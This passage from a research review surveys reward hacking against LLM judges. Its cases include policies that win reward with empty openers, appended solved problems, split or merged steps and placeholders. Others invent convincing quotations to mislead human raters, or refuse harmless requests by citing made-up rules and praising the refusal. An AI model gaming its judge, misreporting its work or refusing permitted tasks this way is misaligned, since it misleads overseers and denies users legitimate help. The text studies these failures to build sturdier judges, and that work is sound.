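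| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Other groups trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM specifically to check answers. An average can hide a serious weakness: General-Verifier rejected most of the texts almost every time but accepted one opener on 87% of a set of competition problems. Judges also differ in which subjects they handle worst. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 0.7% on a broad set of subjects and 28.2% on competition mathematics, while GPT-4o averaged 21.5% on school arithmetic and 3.6% on the competition problems. All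 these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current models.

Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't have revealed any of this. On normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). But normal answers almost always contain a result, and a policy under training can drift towards texts that no test set includes.

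### When the judge solves the problem itself

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges did not reliably have lower false-positive rates. The rates were lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, where the model barely agreed with human graders. They rose at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge tends to solve the question and compare its own solution with the reference, ignoring the answer it should be grading. They had noticed Claude 4 sometimes doing this. If they are right, hiding the question should help, because the judge then has nothing to solve. Hiding it cut Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to 0.0% on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder school mathematics. On open-ended reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the suggested mechanism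 probably isn't the whole explanation. Hiding the question is also impractical for many such tasks, since whether two longer answers agree can depend on what was asked.

The researchers also tried a common remedy, asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five samples. The average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The effect also varied by subject. The larger Qwen judge's rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on the broad set of subjects but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on school arithmetic, where the smaller judge's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Both LLaMA judges improved on average, although the larger one also got worse on arithmetic.

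Because the judges got the step-by-step prompt and voting together, these figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Voting alone can make a judge's more likely verdict even more likely, including when that verdict is wrong. If a judge accepts a text with probability 80% on each independent try, a majority of five accepts it 94% of the time, while a 20% probability falls to 6%. But voting alone could not make a judge that usually rejects an empty answer usually accept it, so the step-by-step prompt probably contributed to the smaller Qwen judge's higher error rate.

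### Master-RM: training on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues responded by training a judge on examples of the failure. They started from an existing collection of 160,000 answers, each with a question, a reference answer and a label from a larger model. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it incorrect. These first sentences typically restate the task without solving it. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 examples to produce Master-RM, in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

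The smaller version's false-positive rate averaged 0.1%, with a high of 2.9%, while the larger version's averaged 0.8%, with a high of 5.4%. None of the ten test texts appeared in the training data. Accuracy on normal answers hardly fell. The 7-billion-parameter version agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.90 and scored 94.5% on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that have a reference answer.

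Ordinary training in comparing answers with references accounts for most of the reduction. Training the same base model on only the original 160,000 examples, which produced Multi-sub RM, lowered the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the truncated examples removed most of the remainder, chiefly on open-ended reasoning questions, where the rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

Both Master-RM versions were tested on a fixed list of texts, whereas a policy keeps producing new ones. New openers aren't hard to find. The researchers searched about 1.5 million short entries for ones close in meaning to three known openers, and the six they tested on GPT-4o had an average false-positive rate of 26.3% on school arithmetic. They did not report the same test for Master-RM. They also left phrases at the end of an answer, such as signs of self-checking, for future work. These phrases are closer to the claims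 in *OPD Before RL*. A judge that rejects empty openers may still accept a complete but wrong solution, which has none of these surface signs.

### A solved problem appended to an unsolved one

An answer can also reason correctly about the wrong question. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models, which check a solution step by step, and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter policy in mathematics. One version writes a rationale for each step before marking it correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes or no on the whole solution. A second marks the steps without rationales, and a third gives only the final verdict. None is given the correct answer.

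When the reward was the final verdict, all three versions of the reward model failed. The policy learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated problem with its solution. The reward model graded the appended problem instead and gave full reward. For both step-by-step versions, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems dropped to nearly zero. The verdict-only version collapsed at about step 400. Written rationales gave no protection because a rationale can be accurate about every step it discusses and still concern the wrong problem.

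A rule that a program can enforce stopped it. An answer earned a reward only if it had exactly one section marked as the answer, one boxed result and nothing after the answer. With this rule, the version with rationales became useful for training: the policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking final answers against the correct ones. But the rule depends on a rigid layout, which the researchers had first taught the policy with 113,000 worked examples. A letter or medical advice has no boxed result, and a program couldn't easily tell where a second topic begins.

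Rahman and colleagues found two more exploits when they rewarded individual steps as well. One formula gave 40% of the reward for the share of steps marked correct and 60% for the final verdict:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

A solution with five steps, one of them wrong, earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32 when the verdict is "no". Splitting the same reasoning into 20 steps, with one still wrong, raises the reward to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38. The policy did split its steps during training, using 19 for one problem early on and 39 later, with simple additions spread over several lines. The reward model also had more trouble judging long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong.

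Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The policy then did the opposite and put its whole solution in a single step, which could earn the full step reward. In both cases, the policy raised its reward by changing how it divided up its work, without improving its mathematics.

### Placeholders that the judge fills in

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, describe a case in which the judge's written reasoning supplies the missing answer. They trained a model to propose research ideas by giving it a research question from a published paper and asking it to suggest a method. The judge sees the question, the proposal and that paper's abstract, and gives a reward of 1 if the proposal matches the paper's central idea.

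The policy began to produce incomplete text with a placeholder where the idea should have been. The judge, which already had the question and the abstract in its prompt, filled the gap with an idea of its own in its written reasoning. It then compared that idea with the abstract, found a close match and gave a reward of 1. Large judges that seem to solve problems for themselves also confuse their own work with the answer they are grading, but here the mistake happened in the text that should have explained the verdict.

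Wang and colleagues' quotation check looks well suited to this failure, because a program searching the answer would not find the judge's idea there. After trying more than fifty prompts for the judge, Salimi and colleagues replaced it with three copies of GPT-OSS, a 120-billion-parameter model. Two act as analysts, who break the proposal and the published idea into their main components and discuss whether they match. The third reads the discussion and decides.

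The researchers tested successive judges on 177 proposals that seven experts had labelled by majority vote. Precision, the share of accepted proposals that the experts also considered matches, was 0.85 for a single judge, 0.906 with one analyst and 1.00 for the final design. A precision of 0.85 means that 15% of acceptances were wrong, which is not the same as a false-positive rate of 15%.

The final judge achieved perfect precision by accepting few proposals. Its recall was 0.30, so it rejected seven out of ten proposals that the experts considered matches. A variant without the deciding model also had perfect precision, but its recall was only 0.033. This strictness protects against false rewards, but it also leaves most of the policy's good proposals unrewarded. The precision estimate is also uncertain because the judge accepted so few proposals. If 60 of the 177 proposals were true matches,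 for example, the judge would have accepted only 18, and 18 acceptances without a mistake are compatible with a true error rate of about 15%.

Experts preferred the trained policy's ideas to the original model's on 30 open research questions. On a five-point scale, the average rating for novelty rose from 2.83 to 3.43 and for effectiveness from 2.93 to 3.38, while feasibility fell from 3.29 to 3.13. But the trained policy had an advantage because it wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it rated most novel.

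## Wrong answers that judges find plausible

The train answer that gives 10:55 contains no self-praise and includes every step, so a judge that looks for signs of careful work will find them. Rules against self-praise don't help, because a judge can only reject this answer by detecting that the sum is wrong. Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a preprint from July 2026, measured the effect of training a policy with a judge that often misses such errors.

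### A model that learns from its own approval

Zhou used one small model, Qwen3-4B, as both policy and judge. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, each with a single number as its answer. In each iteration, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model, prompted as a strict grader, then scored every answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance. When it accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, the two formed a training pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model, made the accepted answer more probable and the rejected one less probable.

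The judge had no access to the correct number. Its prompt included an instruction to solve the problem independently when there was no answer key, but nothing enforced this, and the judge had only 256 tokens for its scores and a short explanation. The prompt listed the scores before the explanation, so the explanation probably had little influence on them. A program outside the training loop compared each final answer with the correct one.

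On the full test set of 1,319 questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. Accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. With longer training, over five iterations audited on 128 questions, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy stayed flat.

Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, the judge might have become more lenient. Zhou tested this by keeping the original model as a fixed judge and showing it wrong answers from before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, although the number of wrong answers hardly changed. The rate rose from 0.44 to 0.93 with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 0.60 to 0.89 with the 14-billion-parameter one. Because the judge was fixed, the answers must have become more convincing.

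The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that passed before. They were clearly structured but contained arithmetic errors. Zhou takes this as evidence against a surface trick such as padding. But a shorter answer gives a judge fewer steps in which to find the mistake, which may partly explain why these passed.

Zhou also repeated the training with the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct final answers instead of the judge's approval. The gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. In the run with the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from the judge's reward, not from DPO.

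### Where the gap comes from

A judge's pass rate has two sources, the correct answers it accepts and the wrong ones it accepts:

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the gap. The true-positive rate is 1 minus the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, so the result simplifies to:

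gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

Before training, accuracy was 0.209, the false-positive rate 0.651 and the true-positive rate 0.964. Accepted correct answers contributed 0.209 × 0.964 = 0.201 to the pass rate, and accepted wrong answers contributed 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.515. These sum to 0.716, the pass rate Zhou measured. The false-negative rate was 0.036, so rejected correct answers made up 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.008 of all answers, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy was 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507.

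More than two thirds of the final gap of 0.735 therefore existed before training. A judge this lenient would have overstated the model's accuracy in an ordinary evaluation too. Training added the remaining 0.23, and only this part is reward hacking.

No false-positive rate can exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. The gap can be at most 0.80 for a policy that is right 20% of the time, and at most 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time. This bound follows from the definitions, so no experiment could disprove it, although Zhou describes it as falsifiable. Experiments can measure how close the gap gets to the bound after training, and here it reached about 92% of the bound.

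Zhou found much smaller gaps where accuracy was higher. When the policy could reason at length before answering, it got 76% to 88% of the answers right, and the gap was between 0.086 and 0.125. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the policy was right 89% of the time and the gap was slightly negative, at −0.041, because the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted. Hard questions alone don't produce a large gap. On difficult competition problems, the policy was right 64% of the time when it could reason at length, and the gap before training was 0.086, although the upper bound was 0.36.

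The judge's strictness also matters. When Llama-3.1-8B served as both policy and judge, it initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and the inflation was weaker. Across the set-ups, Zhou could rank the severity of the inflation by multiplying the starting false-positive rate by the share of wrong answers.

The gap in the main experiment is large because the policy was artificially handicapped. Zhou switched off its reasoning and made it return a short structured answer, so it got only a fifth of the problems right. When allowed to reason, Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of them. School arithmetic without reasoning is thus a stand-in for tasks that a policy gets wrong most of the time without such a handicap, and it is uncertain how well it represents them.

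### The same errors pass other judges

Zhou had several other models grade the same answers, without further training. These judges would catch the errors if the policy had merely learned the quirks of its own judge. The table gives each judge's false-positive rate before and after the policy's training, and its discrimination afterwards (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate). The figures come from the run with the smallest effect.

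| Judge | Before | After | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.051 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after the training, although only Qwen3-4B had supplied the reward. The Llama judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose least, but by then it also accepted only 65% of correct answers, so the smaller rise was partly because it was strict with all answers. Qwen3-14B was the best at telling correct answers from wrong ones after the training, but it still accepted three quarters of the wrong ones.

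These results look less favourable to outside judges than a broader comparison by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They tested 37 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. Each model both solved the problems and checked solutions, its own and other models', and reasoned in writing before each verdict. The researchers wanted to know how much a solver gains if it keeps sampling until a checker accepts one of its answers. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of accepted answers equals the checker's precision, so they define:

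verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Before training, Zhou's judge is a weak filter, with a precision of 0.201/0.716, or 0.28, and a gain of 0.07. After training, the rates in the table imply a precision of about 0.21 and a gain of only 0.01, so the judge barely filters answers.

Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked their own solutions, larger gains when they checked other models in the same family, and the largest when they checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were by comparing numerical representations of the texts. Even when the models came from different families, greater similarity was associated with more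 false positives and a smaller gain.

Self-checking may seem weak partly because some models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles and less with factual recall, because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

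None of the solvers in that comparison were rewarded for convincing anyone. Zhou also trained the Qwen policy directly against the Llama judge, and the gap reached 0.40, compared with 0.61 when the policy was trained against its own judgement on the same 128 questions. Using another family's judge therefore reduced the gap, but it was still large. A judge from a different family is also not always better. Even before training, Gemma-3-12B accepted more of the policy's wrong answers than the policy's own model did.

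### Why panels add little

Developers often combine several judges and hope that one will catch what another misses. Zhou built a panel from Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B that accepted an answer only if all three models did. Before the policy's training, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers. Afterwards it accepted 55% in the run shown in the table and 65% on average over three runs. In the run shown, the panel did hardly better than the Llama judge alone, which accepted 57%.

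One reason is that the judges share errors. If the three had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted 24% of wrong answers before training (0.651 × 0.480 × 0.764) and 47% afterwards (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). The panel's actual rate was 20 percentage points higher than this before training and 8 points higher afterwards. So the judges already shared many errors before training, and training worked mainly by raising the rate at which each judge accepted wrong answers. Once every judge accepts more than half of the wrong answers, even requiring a unanimous vote can let many through.

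Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the panel's false-positive rate from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. An answer earned a reward only if it convinced all three judges, so training favoured errors that all three would accept. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, also accepted more of the wrong answers, 85% compared with 56% before. It belongs to the same model family as the policy and one of the judges, however, so it is not a fully independent check.

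Larger panels of stronger models have the same problem on fixed tests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. To estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, in which k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors:

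effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel had as much information as 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two related data sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

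Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The three averaged 92% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.56, and made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, they amounted to 1.4 independent votes. Two independent judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on 0.6% of them. With an error correlation of 0.56, they would both be wrong on nearly 5%.

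The correlation may be overstated, because an error here means a disagreement with the data set's label. If a few pairs are mislabelled and all three judges are right about them, those pairs count as shared errors, and they affect the correlation more when the judges make so few errors overall.

Combining judges of different strength can make their errors more independent, but this evidently helps only if the additional judges are good enough. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open ones. A mixed panel of eleven judges had 3.8 effective votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the mixed panel did better, reaching 71.3%, while the three leading models averaged 71% individually and 68% as a panel.

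Neither test involved an attempt to fool the judges. Training moves a policy towards whatever its judges accept, including the errors they share, so the same panel could do worse if it supplied the reward.

### Runs that inflated and runs that didn't

Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five seeds and 256 test questions for each. In three runs, the pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86, with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, it ended at 0.60 and 0.64, below where it had started. Chance can evidently affect whether a policy finds errors that its judge accepts, so a single run without a rise in the pass rate doesn't show that a judge is safe.

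In the inflated runs, the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82, and the answers became longer. The share of answers cut off by the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%, compared with 12% and 23% in the two clean runs. If 81% of a set of answers passed and 40% were cut off, at least 21% must have been both cut off and accepted. Some of the inflation in Gemma may therefore have come from unfinished answers, whereas Qwen's wrong solutions were short and tidy. Qwen3-4B's false-positive rate on these answers also rose, from 0.35 to above 0.61 in the two inflated runs it graded, but fell slightly in the clean one.

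### Choosing among sixteen programs

Selection can have the same effect without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B, this time with reasoning switched on, write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The same model judged the programs by reading them, and hidden tests determined which ones worked. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true success rate was 0.20 with one program per problem and 0.588 when the judge chose from 16. The true success rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

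Part of that growth is automatic, because even a judge that accepts at random will nearly always find one of 16 candidates to accept. But the chosen programs were hardly any better. Across all problems, the judge accepted about 88% of working programs and 45% of faulty ones, but it has to choose among programs for the same problem. If all 16 programs for a hard problem are faulty, the judge has no working one to choose and will probably accept a faulty one.

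When other judges graded the same programs, a larger Qwen model reduced the gap to 0.378, and Gemma-3-12B had a gap of 0.522. Under strict instructions, Llama-3.1-8B rejected so many working programs that its gap was −0.106, but under lenient instructions its gap was 0.722. The programs and tests were identical, so Llama's pass rate depended far more on the prompt than on the quality of the code.

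In a separate test on single programs, three judges from two model families unanimously accepted 16% of the faulty programs. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 7%. Zhou also tried selection on 30 competition mathematics problems, with Ministral-3-8B judging its own answers, and the gap reached 0.348. That estimate is rough because nearly a third of the answers had no readable final result.

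All of these experiments come from one author's preprint. The models have at most 14 billion parameters, most of the tasks are school mathematics, and the judges are prompted models that were not trained to write critiques. A separate team at Google DeepMind has seen a similar pattern on harder problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained policies on competition mathematics with a language model as judge. In every set-up they tried, a single policy trained this way learned to fool the judge. The judge's reward kept increasing, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell.

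That early rise, which did not occur in Zhou's experiment, shows that a flawed judge can still improve a policy's accuracy before exploitation lowers it. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton added an opponent that criticises each solution before the judge decides, true accuracy rose to a higher peak and then levelled off instead of falling. This closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. The opponent also fooled the judge, for example by using capital letters and claiming catastrophic flaws, and accuracy collapsed unless the researchers limited the length of its visible criticism.

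### Earlier evidence from essays and human raters

Two studies from 2024 had already compared a model's apparent success with the real quality of its work. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues had a model revise college application essays while a second copy gave written feedback and a score from 1 to 10. The model's parameters never changed. It revised each of 23 human-written essays five times, and three human annotators rated every version against the same rubric.

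When GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged the essays, its scores rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell at the last revision. The two sets of scores agreed only on grammar and punctuation, and diverged on depth, detail and style. GPT-4 also overrated its own essays, but the human scores for them eventually rose too.

Pan and colleagues suspect that writer and judge exploited the same weaknesses because they were the same model. In one of their controls, however, a fresh copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the preceding conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. If the weakness lay in the model alone, this copy should have overrated the essays too. The gap between judge and human scores was also not statistically significant when writer and judge saw different amounts of the earlier exchange. The shared conversation therefore seems to have mattered more than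 the shared model. In Zhou's result, by contrast, judges that had seen nothing of the training still accepted the errors.

Wrong answers can mislead people too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to grade a model's answers before and after training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and the raters had three minutes to check it. In the other, the model wrote a program, which the raters had ten minutes to examine and test. The reading task used two reward models, one trained on gradings of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. In the programming task, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests.

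The raters approved more answers after training, but correctness barely changed. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

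On the programming task, the raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not being careless. But the wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. On the reading task, the model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments were no longer self-contradictory.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that ordinary training caused this. They found from the code that the reward models for the reading task never saw the story, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The policy saw only the opening of each story. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. In the programming task, the code cut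 off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 and letting it reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they hid the story from the reward model and cut the policy's passages short again, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. This second run doesn't fit their conclusion that the missing context entirely explains the original hacking, because the context was missing again and accuracy didn't decline. Their definition of hacking is also narrow, because a reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance has risen without improvement, even if accuracy doesn't fall.

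They did not repeat the human grading. The raters in the original experiment did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but the reading results are weak evidence that a policy would learn to mislead people if both it and the reward model used to train it could read the full story.

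## Does writing a critique make a judge harder to fool?

Most of the judges that accepted these wrong answers gave a score or a verdict with little written analysis. A judge that has to describe an answer's faults before scoring it might notice a wrong sum that it would otherwise overlook. Researchers have tested this on fixed sets of answers, some chosen to mislead, and by training policies against the judge, which is a harder test because the policy adapts to the judge.

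### Critiques help on deceptive test pairs

The early evidence favoured critiques. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a short critique of each answer in 5,000 pairs that people had labelled. They trained scalar reward models on the answers with the critiques appended. At test time, the same language model critiqued the new answers. One test was Chat Hard, a part of RewardBench with 456 trick questions and subtly different answers, where the worse answer often looks better. The table shows Chat Hard accuracy for reward models built from three starting models, with critiques from different writers.

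| Starting model | No critiques | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Command R+ | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64.3% | 49.3% | 69.5% | 70.0% |
| Command 35B, base version | 69.3% | 69.5% | 71.5% | 79.6% |
| Command R, 35B | 73.9% | 71.7% | 77.0% | 82.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points, but the weakest critic's critiques lowered it by 15 points in one case. A reward model that relies on a critique evidently repeats the critic's mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques helped Command R, which had already been trained on a large amount of preference data, only on Chat Hard and slightly lowered its accuracy on the other three parts of RewardBench.

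A separate model wrote these critiques, unlike in CLoud or Critic-RM, where the reward model writes its own. The closest case to self-critique, a reward model that started from Command R and read Command R's critiques, improved only from 73.9% to 75.0%, so much of the larger gains may come from the stronger critic's knowledge. Ye and colleagues also asked Command R+ to score the test answers itself. Its accuracy on Chat Hard was 27.7% without a critique and 36.4% when it wrote one first, which suggests that the writing itself helps. Both figures are probably low because the scores ran only from 0 to 10 and a tie counted as a mistake.

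Nobody trained a policy against these reward models. The researchers assumed that a more accurate reward model would lead to a better policy.

### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested that assumption in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They adapted the design of Gao and colleagues, using a strong "gold" judge in place of people. This judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9 on how well they followed instructions and how helpful, accurate and harmless they were.

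The researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning along with its score, and then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

A prediction that is off by two points earns a reward of 0.95, and one that is off by nine earns 0. The reasoning is effectively a critique, since it discusses the answer before giving the score. Like other rewards based only on the verdict, this one does not depend on whether the reasoning is true.

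Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small policies, built from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 other prompts.

Nearly every policy eventually received close to the maximum score from its training judge. When the training judge was a non-reasoning model, the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Neither a larger training judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall, though a larger judge delayed it and raised the peak. With high-effort reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold scores still declined, but less than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

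The next table shows how closely each of seven judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, and what happened in training. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
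| 8B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | more hacking than at medium effort |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | higher than at low effort, lower than at high |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers did not predict how well the policy trained with it would do. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did not seem to, although it agreed with the gold judge less than either 14-billion-parameter one did. Three judges had an agreement of about 86, but the policies trained with them performed very differently.

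Longer reasoning helped. The researchers trained new judges on the gold judge's reasoning at three effort settings, and these judges wrote an average of 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. But writing before scoring was not enough, because a judge also had to learn from the gold judge's reasoning. Judges that developed their own reasoning through reinforcement learning, without examples from the gold judge, led to the same kind of hacking as non-reasoning judges.

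### High scores for refusing to answer

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the policy had learned one strategy for every request. It refused, cited a made-up rule against such requests, and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. For example, it refused to write an essay about habits that lead to success.

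The gold judge gave such answers very high scores. In one example from the paper, the judge wrote out its reasoning before scoring the answer. It treated the invented rule as real, concluded that refusing was correct, noted nothing suspicious and awarded 9 out of 9. The researchers changed the judge's instructions several times, including adding rules aimed at this strategy, but it still failed to detect the pattern.

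The answers also fooled a judge that played no part in the training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but it scored 39.1% on hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares two answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. This second policy attributed extra requirements to the user, met them in its answers and repeatedly praised those answers. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the requirements as genuine, which put the baseline's answer at a disadvantage.

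This undermines the finding that reasoning judges produce better policies. The gold judge did give those policies higher scores, but late in the Llama policy's training it was rewarding refusals to do harmless tasks. Learning from the gold judge's reasoning probably gave the smaller judges similar weaknesses, so answers that fooled them also fooled the gold judge. A non-reasoning judge has more weaknesses of its own, so answers that exploit them get lower gold scores. This would also explain why reasoning judges without that training did not have the same success. The slow early rise in the gold scores may have been real improvement, but we can't tell without human ratings or a hidden check of quality.

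It also shows a limit of audits with a held-out judge. Here the training judge and the gold judge both gave high scores, so the small gap between them would have looked reassuring. Zhou's hidden check of final answers avoids this problem because wording cannot influence it.

The Llama policy is the worst documented case. The Qwen policies scored lower on Arena-Hard, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models. The Llama policies fooled two judges from 2025, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so newer judges may resist this strategy.

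### Influences missing from the written reasoning

A judge's reasoning doesn't always show what swayed its verdict, so a developer can't rely on reading it to find and discard bad verdicts. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Context Over Content*. They gave three judges the same 1,520 answers, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and asked whether each was safe, changing only the judges' instructions. The baseline instructions mentioned no consequences. Three other versions added a notice about the model that had supposedly written the answers. One said that low scores would lead to its retraining, another that they would lead to its permanent removal, and the third that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

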